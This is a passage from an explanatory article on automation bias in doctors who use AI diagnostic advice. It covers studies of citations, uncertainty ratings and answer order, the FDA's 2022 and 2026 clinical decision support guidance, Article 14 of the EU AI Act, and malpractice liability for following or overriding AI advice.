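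This seems to contradict the trial with planted errors, in which trained physicians lost 14 points. The two studies differ in subject and task, and the physicians in Pakistan were compared with colleagues who had good advice, which makes any loss look bigger. According to Xu, an expert can check the model's reasons against existing knowledge, while a beginner treats them as part of the evidence. If so, experience protects doctors only within their own field.

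### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

Chanda and colleagues built CORA and tested whether its citations help doctors check its advice. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. The errors were the model's own, so they may resemble errors in practice more closely than planted ones would.

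The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed its advice. They would have reached 94% if they had switched whenever only CORA was right and kept their own answer whenever only they were right.

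CORA also tended to make mistakes on questions that the physicians found difficult. The physicians had been right on their own in 73% of decisions where CORA was right, but in only 52% of those where it was wrong. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap in errors.

The physicians' own ratings of the citations show when they changed their minds.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
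|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who found no support for the advice resisted nearly all of the wrong advice, but also most of the right advice. Those who found support accepted 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice. In signal detection terms, a supportive citation was associated with a much more lenient criterion for accepting advice, but not with better discrimination between right and wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven when the passage does not prove it.

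The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions and has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages more generously. In that case, the citations did not cause them to change their minds. Researchers would have to vary the citations at random to test whether citations change physicians' minds, but the study had no version of CORA without them.

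Relying on the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found support. But to catch the remaining errors, a doctor has to check whether the cited passage supports the specific recommendation, not just whether it is relevant. If CORA recommends one drug over another for rosacea, the doctor needs a passage that compares the two, preferably in patients like the one being treated, rather than one that only says the first drug treats rosacea.

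### Warning lights, alternatives and the order of answers

A model can also show how uncertain its answer is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

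This is one of the few aids with a clear benefit for professionals. The score covered sound recommendations as well as flawed ones, so a general increase in suspicion would not easily explain the benefit. The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The planted errors may also make the light look more useful than it is. The researchers put them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the same errors to appear in the other three models' answers. When a misleading case causes one model to make a mistake, the others may make it too, and the light would then be green.

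A doctor who sees a red light knows to look harder but not where. A list of alternative diagnoses might give the doctor something more specific to examine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, physicians' accuracy rose by 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses and by 5.0 points with the model's standard answer. Either increase could be due to chance. The format of the advice did matter in that study, so these two results do not rule out that other kinds of explanation could help.

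Another approach is to withhold the recommendation and let doctors test their own hypotheses. *Can Less Be More?*, a 2025 experiment by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, compared this with giving a single recommendation and its supporting reasons. Eleven physicians and 10 medical students judged broken forearms in children, and a quarter of the cases came with wrong advice. Doctors, rather than a language model, scripted the advice. The effect of the choice of system did not differ significantly between physicians and students, even on the cases with wrong advice, but with 21 participants the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

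There is better evidence that the order in which doctor and model answer matters. Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement, and that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw explanations first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians diagnosing hormone disorders rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, but were more easily misled when they saw its output early.

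*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines deference as giving the AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, and notes that whether this is appropriate depends on the quality of the advice and the grounds for accepting it. A newer model than GPT-4o or Llama-4 Scout may be right more often, so a doctor would have good reason to defer to it more, but its remaining errors would perhaps be less obvious.

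## Laws that require advice to be open to professional review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, exempts some decision software from medical device regulation if health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires sellers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible.

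### The American test

The Cures Act sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them to escape regulation as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it reads them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In shortened form, they are:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
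2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, which can be about a patient or come from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

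Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device, and the FDA can require its maker to seek clearance or approval before selling it. The exemption therefore relies on the doctor to do some of the checking that the agency would otherwise do.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer does not have to show that doctors who review the basis of a recommendation find the mistakes in it. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

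### The 2022 reading and the 2026 revision

The FDA published its first final interpretation of the conditions in September 2022. According to *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a copy of that text from the consultancy Innolitics, the agency was worried about automation bias. It thought that users are more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list of options, and that urgency increases this bias. It therefore decided that software failed the third condition if it gave a single specific answer or supported an urgent decision, because it was then directing the doctor and not merely making a recommendation.

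Critics argued that this added requirements not in the statute and held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The agency did not invite public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

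| Feature of the software | 2022 reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold |
| Gives a risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition | The FDA tolerates some scores, such as long-term heart risk, under the same policy |
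| Supports an urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |
| Describes its method | Summary of the "logic or methods" | Summary of the "general approach", in detail that suits the user |

The revision keeps the general warning about automation bias but drops the claim that single answers make this bias more likely. That claim is plausible, but giving a list instead does not reliably prevent the bias. In the radiology experiment with language models, physicians did not do clearly better with a list of diagnoses than with the model's standard answer.

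The change to the description of method could matter more to an expert who wants to dispute the advice. "We trained a statistical model on hospital records" describes a general approach, but a doctor can hardly find a faulty step in it. The FDA still says that seeing clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient helps the doctor understand the recommendation. It also expects developers to explain the basis even if the software is proprietary, so fear of helping competitors, which Woods had heard from developers in the 1980s, would not be an acceptable reason to withhold it. But the guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

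### The test applied to MYCIN

A modern program like MYCIN would probably pass the first two conditions, because the doctor types in the result of the Gram stain and the FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information. If the program instead analysed a camera image of the stain, it would fail the first condition, however clearly it displayed its rules. The same condition keeps programs that read mammograms, chest X-rays or electrocardiograms under device regulation, so the exemption does not cover most of the systems in the experiments on planted errors.

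The third condition is harder to meet because MYCIN recommended one treatment, although it could have displayed its ranking of the drugs as a list of options, which the FDA accepts. The 2026 guidance includes a closely similar example, in which software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff, that this software fails the third condition but is covered by the policy of not enforcing the rules.

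That policy applies only if a single option is clinically appropriate, and the FDA gives examples but no method for deciding when this is so. Antibiotics are an odd example because if the specialists in MYCIN's blind test could not agree on which treatments were acceptable, a developer will struggle to show that only one is.

MYCIN's displayed rules would help it meet the fourth condition but would not be enough. The FDA recommends that developers also name the intended patients, list the required inputs, describe the data behind the advice and report how well the software did in studies. Describing MYCIN's data would include telling a distant hospital that the table of drug responses came from Stanford. The scalded man's doctor might also have seen skin lesions on a list of inputs and noticed that the program had never asked about them.

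The urgency of the man's case could still rule out the exemption. The FDA does not think that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This is one reason that software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, remains a device. MYCIN's patients often needed treatment just as urgently. Given an hour, a doctor could follow its rules back to the answer about the burn, but not while the patient was going into shock.

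### The test applied to a model without rules

The FDA's guidance describes a model that has learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites to suggest what a doctor might do after a patient's yearly mammogram. It reads the radiologist's report and the medical record, not the image itself, and the decision is not urgent. It gives the doctor a list of options. The model nevertheless fails the fourth condition, for three reasons:

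- The doctor does not know which information from the record the model is using.
- The doctor does not know enough about the cases it learned from, such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density, to judge whether the results apply to the patient.
- The doctor does not know which variables had the most influence on the recommendation.

All three faults concern disclosure, so a developer could correct them without turning the model into rules. The FDA also lists machine learning among the acceptable methods. The test therefore does not require anything like MYCIN's rule trace. A doctor could learn from such disclosures that the patient's age strongly influenced the advice, but not necessarily whether it had too much influence.

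The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. This is a reason to doubt that naming the influential variables makes a review effective, although X-ray software would fail the first condition anyway.

The FDA accepts clinical guidelines as a basis for recommendations if the software identifies them and explains how the patient matches their criteria. But CORA, a language model that answers from clinical guidelines, sometimes listed passages that did not support its answers. A doctor who reviewed those passages would not have been reviewing the real basis of the recommendation.

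### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells a high-risk system, to supply it in such a way that the people who oversee it are able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
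- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Providers must do this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The article requires a second opinion only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

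A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may do a job listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding which emergency patients need help first. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. These products include medical devices, and software that advises on diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment in the EU.

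MYCIN would not be exempt just because it doesn't use machine learning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, adds a list of AI technologies, including expert systems, for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. A program that helps technicians repair photocopiers would probably fall outside Article 14, because its task isn't listed in Annex III and it has no safety function.

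The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, which would have applied from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products in Annex I. The recitals explaining the amendment do not mention any change to the abilities listed above.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it dealt with quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated by its publisher. A company that wants to prepare early therefore has no official standard for keeping doctors aware of automation bias.

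Some systems may avoid Article 14 for much longer. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a design that was on the market before the relevant date unless its maker changes it significantly. If a private clinic bought a new copy of an old diagnostic program in 2029, the program would not have to meet Article 14. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit the requirements for products in Annex I where other EU laws give equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify when it will do so.

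### What each law demands, and of whom

| | American test | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Must enable review of the basis for its advice | Must enable people to interpret, disregard and stop it |
| Employer | No duties under this test | Must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| Professional | Expected to use their own judgement | Carries out the oversight, with no set standard for catching errors |
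| If the product falls short | It remains a medical device | The provider may not lawfully sell it as a high-risk system in the EU |

The employer's duties in the table come from Article 26 of the Act and address the bind between responsibility and authority that Woods described. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program and makes doctors justify every override in writing, but never asks about mistakes they made by following the program's advice. In the United States, the program would still pass the independent-review test, because the test concerns only the software. In the EU, a doctor could argue that the hospital has not given the people overseeing the program real authority. That argument can't be tested until the duty applies, at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

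The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level. This reduces the burden on small firms but also makes it easier for an employer to offer only a short online course.

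The American test is stricter about the grounds for advice. Doctors can dispute advice more specifically when they know what data the program used and which facts about the patient it lacked. Article 14 is stricter about what doctors can do with the advice, but a doctor with full power to reject an answer may still have no good way to tell whether it is wrong. Neither law directly addresses value judgements, such as how much risk of kidney damage is acceptable to avoid missing a *Pseudomonas* infection.

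### Protection or a false sense of security

These laws protect professional judgement partly by giving developers a reason to disclose how their programs work. Without them, a company loses little by hiding this information. Under the American test, a company that hides it may have to go through FDA review. Some evidence suggests that people can check advice well under the right conditions. Reviewers of default judgments caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, and physicians scored higher when each recommendation came with a traffic-light rating of its reliability. Doctors who want to read the grounds for a recommendation need access to them, even though a law cannot make every doctor read them.

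Ben Green (2022) makes the opposing case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

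Green wrote about government, where an official may have little training in the matter an algorithm assesses. Doctors and other domain experts have more knowledge to check advice against, and in the experiments their experience often gave them some protection. But planted errors misled even the Pakistani physicians who had taken a course on language models. On automation bias, Article 14 requires only awareness, and this result suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

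The criticism is strongest where a law accepts the expert's review in place of other checks, as the American exemption does by freeing qualifying software from FDA review. In the EU, human oversight is one safeguard among several, because a high-risk system must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management. Green's proposal would suit both laws. Before relying on doctors to catch a program's errors, someone would give a group of them cases with known errors and count how many they catch. The FDA's remark about usability testing suggests something similar, but a usability test can show that doctors find and understand an explanation without showing that they reject the incorrect recommendations.

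### Liability for following or overriding advice

Neither the American test nor Article 14 settles who is liable when a professional follows bad advice or rejects good advice. In the United States, courts generally decide malpractice claims by comparing the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is what a competent doctor would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to AI. A doctor who harms a patient by following a program's unusual advice risks liability for departing from the standard of care, but one who rejects unusual advice and gives standard treatment is fairly safe, even if the advice was right. The paper concludes that doctors have a legal incentive to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected this to change if using AI became part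 of the standard of care.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge physicians who accept or reject an AI system's advice. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a standard or an unusual dose of a drug, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the recommended dose was standard, participants judged physicians who accepted it less harshly than those who rejected it. When it was unusual, participants did not judge physicians less harshly for rejecting it and giving the standard dose.

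*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They sided against the radiologist more often if an AI had detected the abnormality than if no AI had been involved. Neither experiment shows how courts decide real cases, because participants read a short account instead of hearing witnesses and lawyers. But both suggest that overriding a program can count against a professional when the patient is harmed.

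This legal pressure changes how readily doctors accept advice without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may accept more of the AI's marks, including false alarms that lead to unnecessary biopsies. An explanation can help a doctor defend a sensible override, for example by showing that a rule assumed a healthy immune system that the patient did not have. But it can also be evidence against a doctor who followed the advice, because a lawyer can ask why the doctor did not notice a faulty rule shown on the screen.
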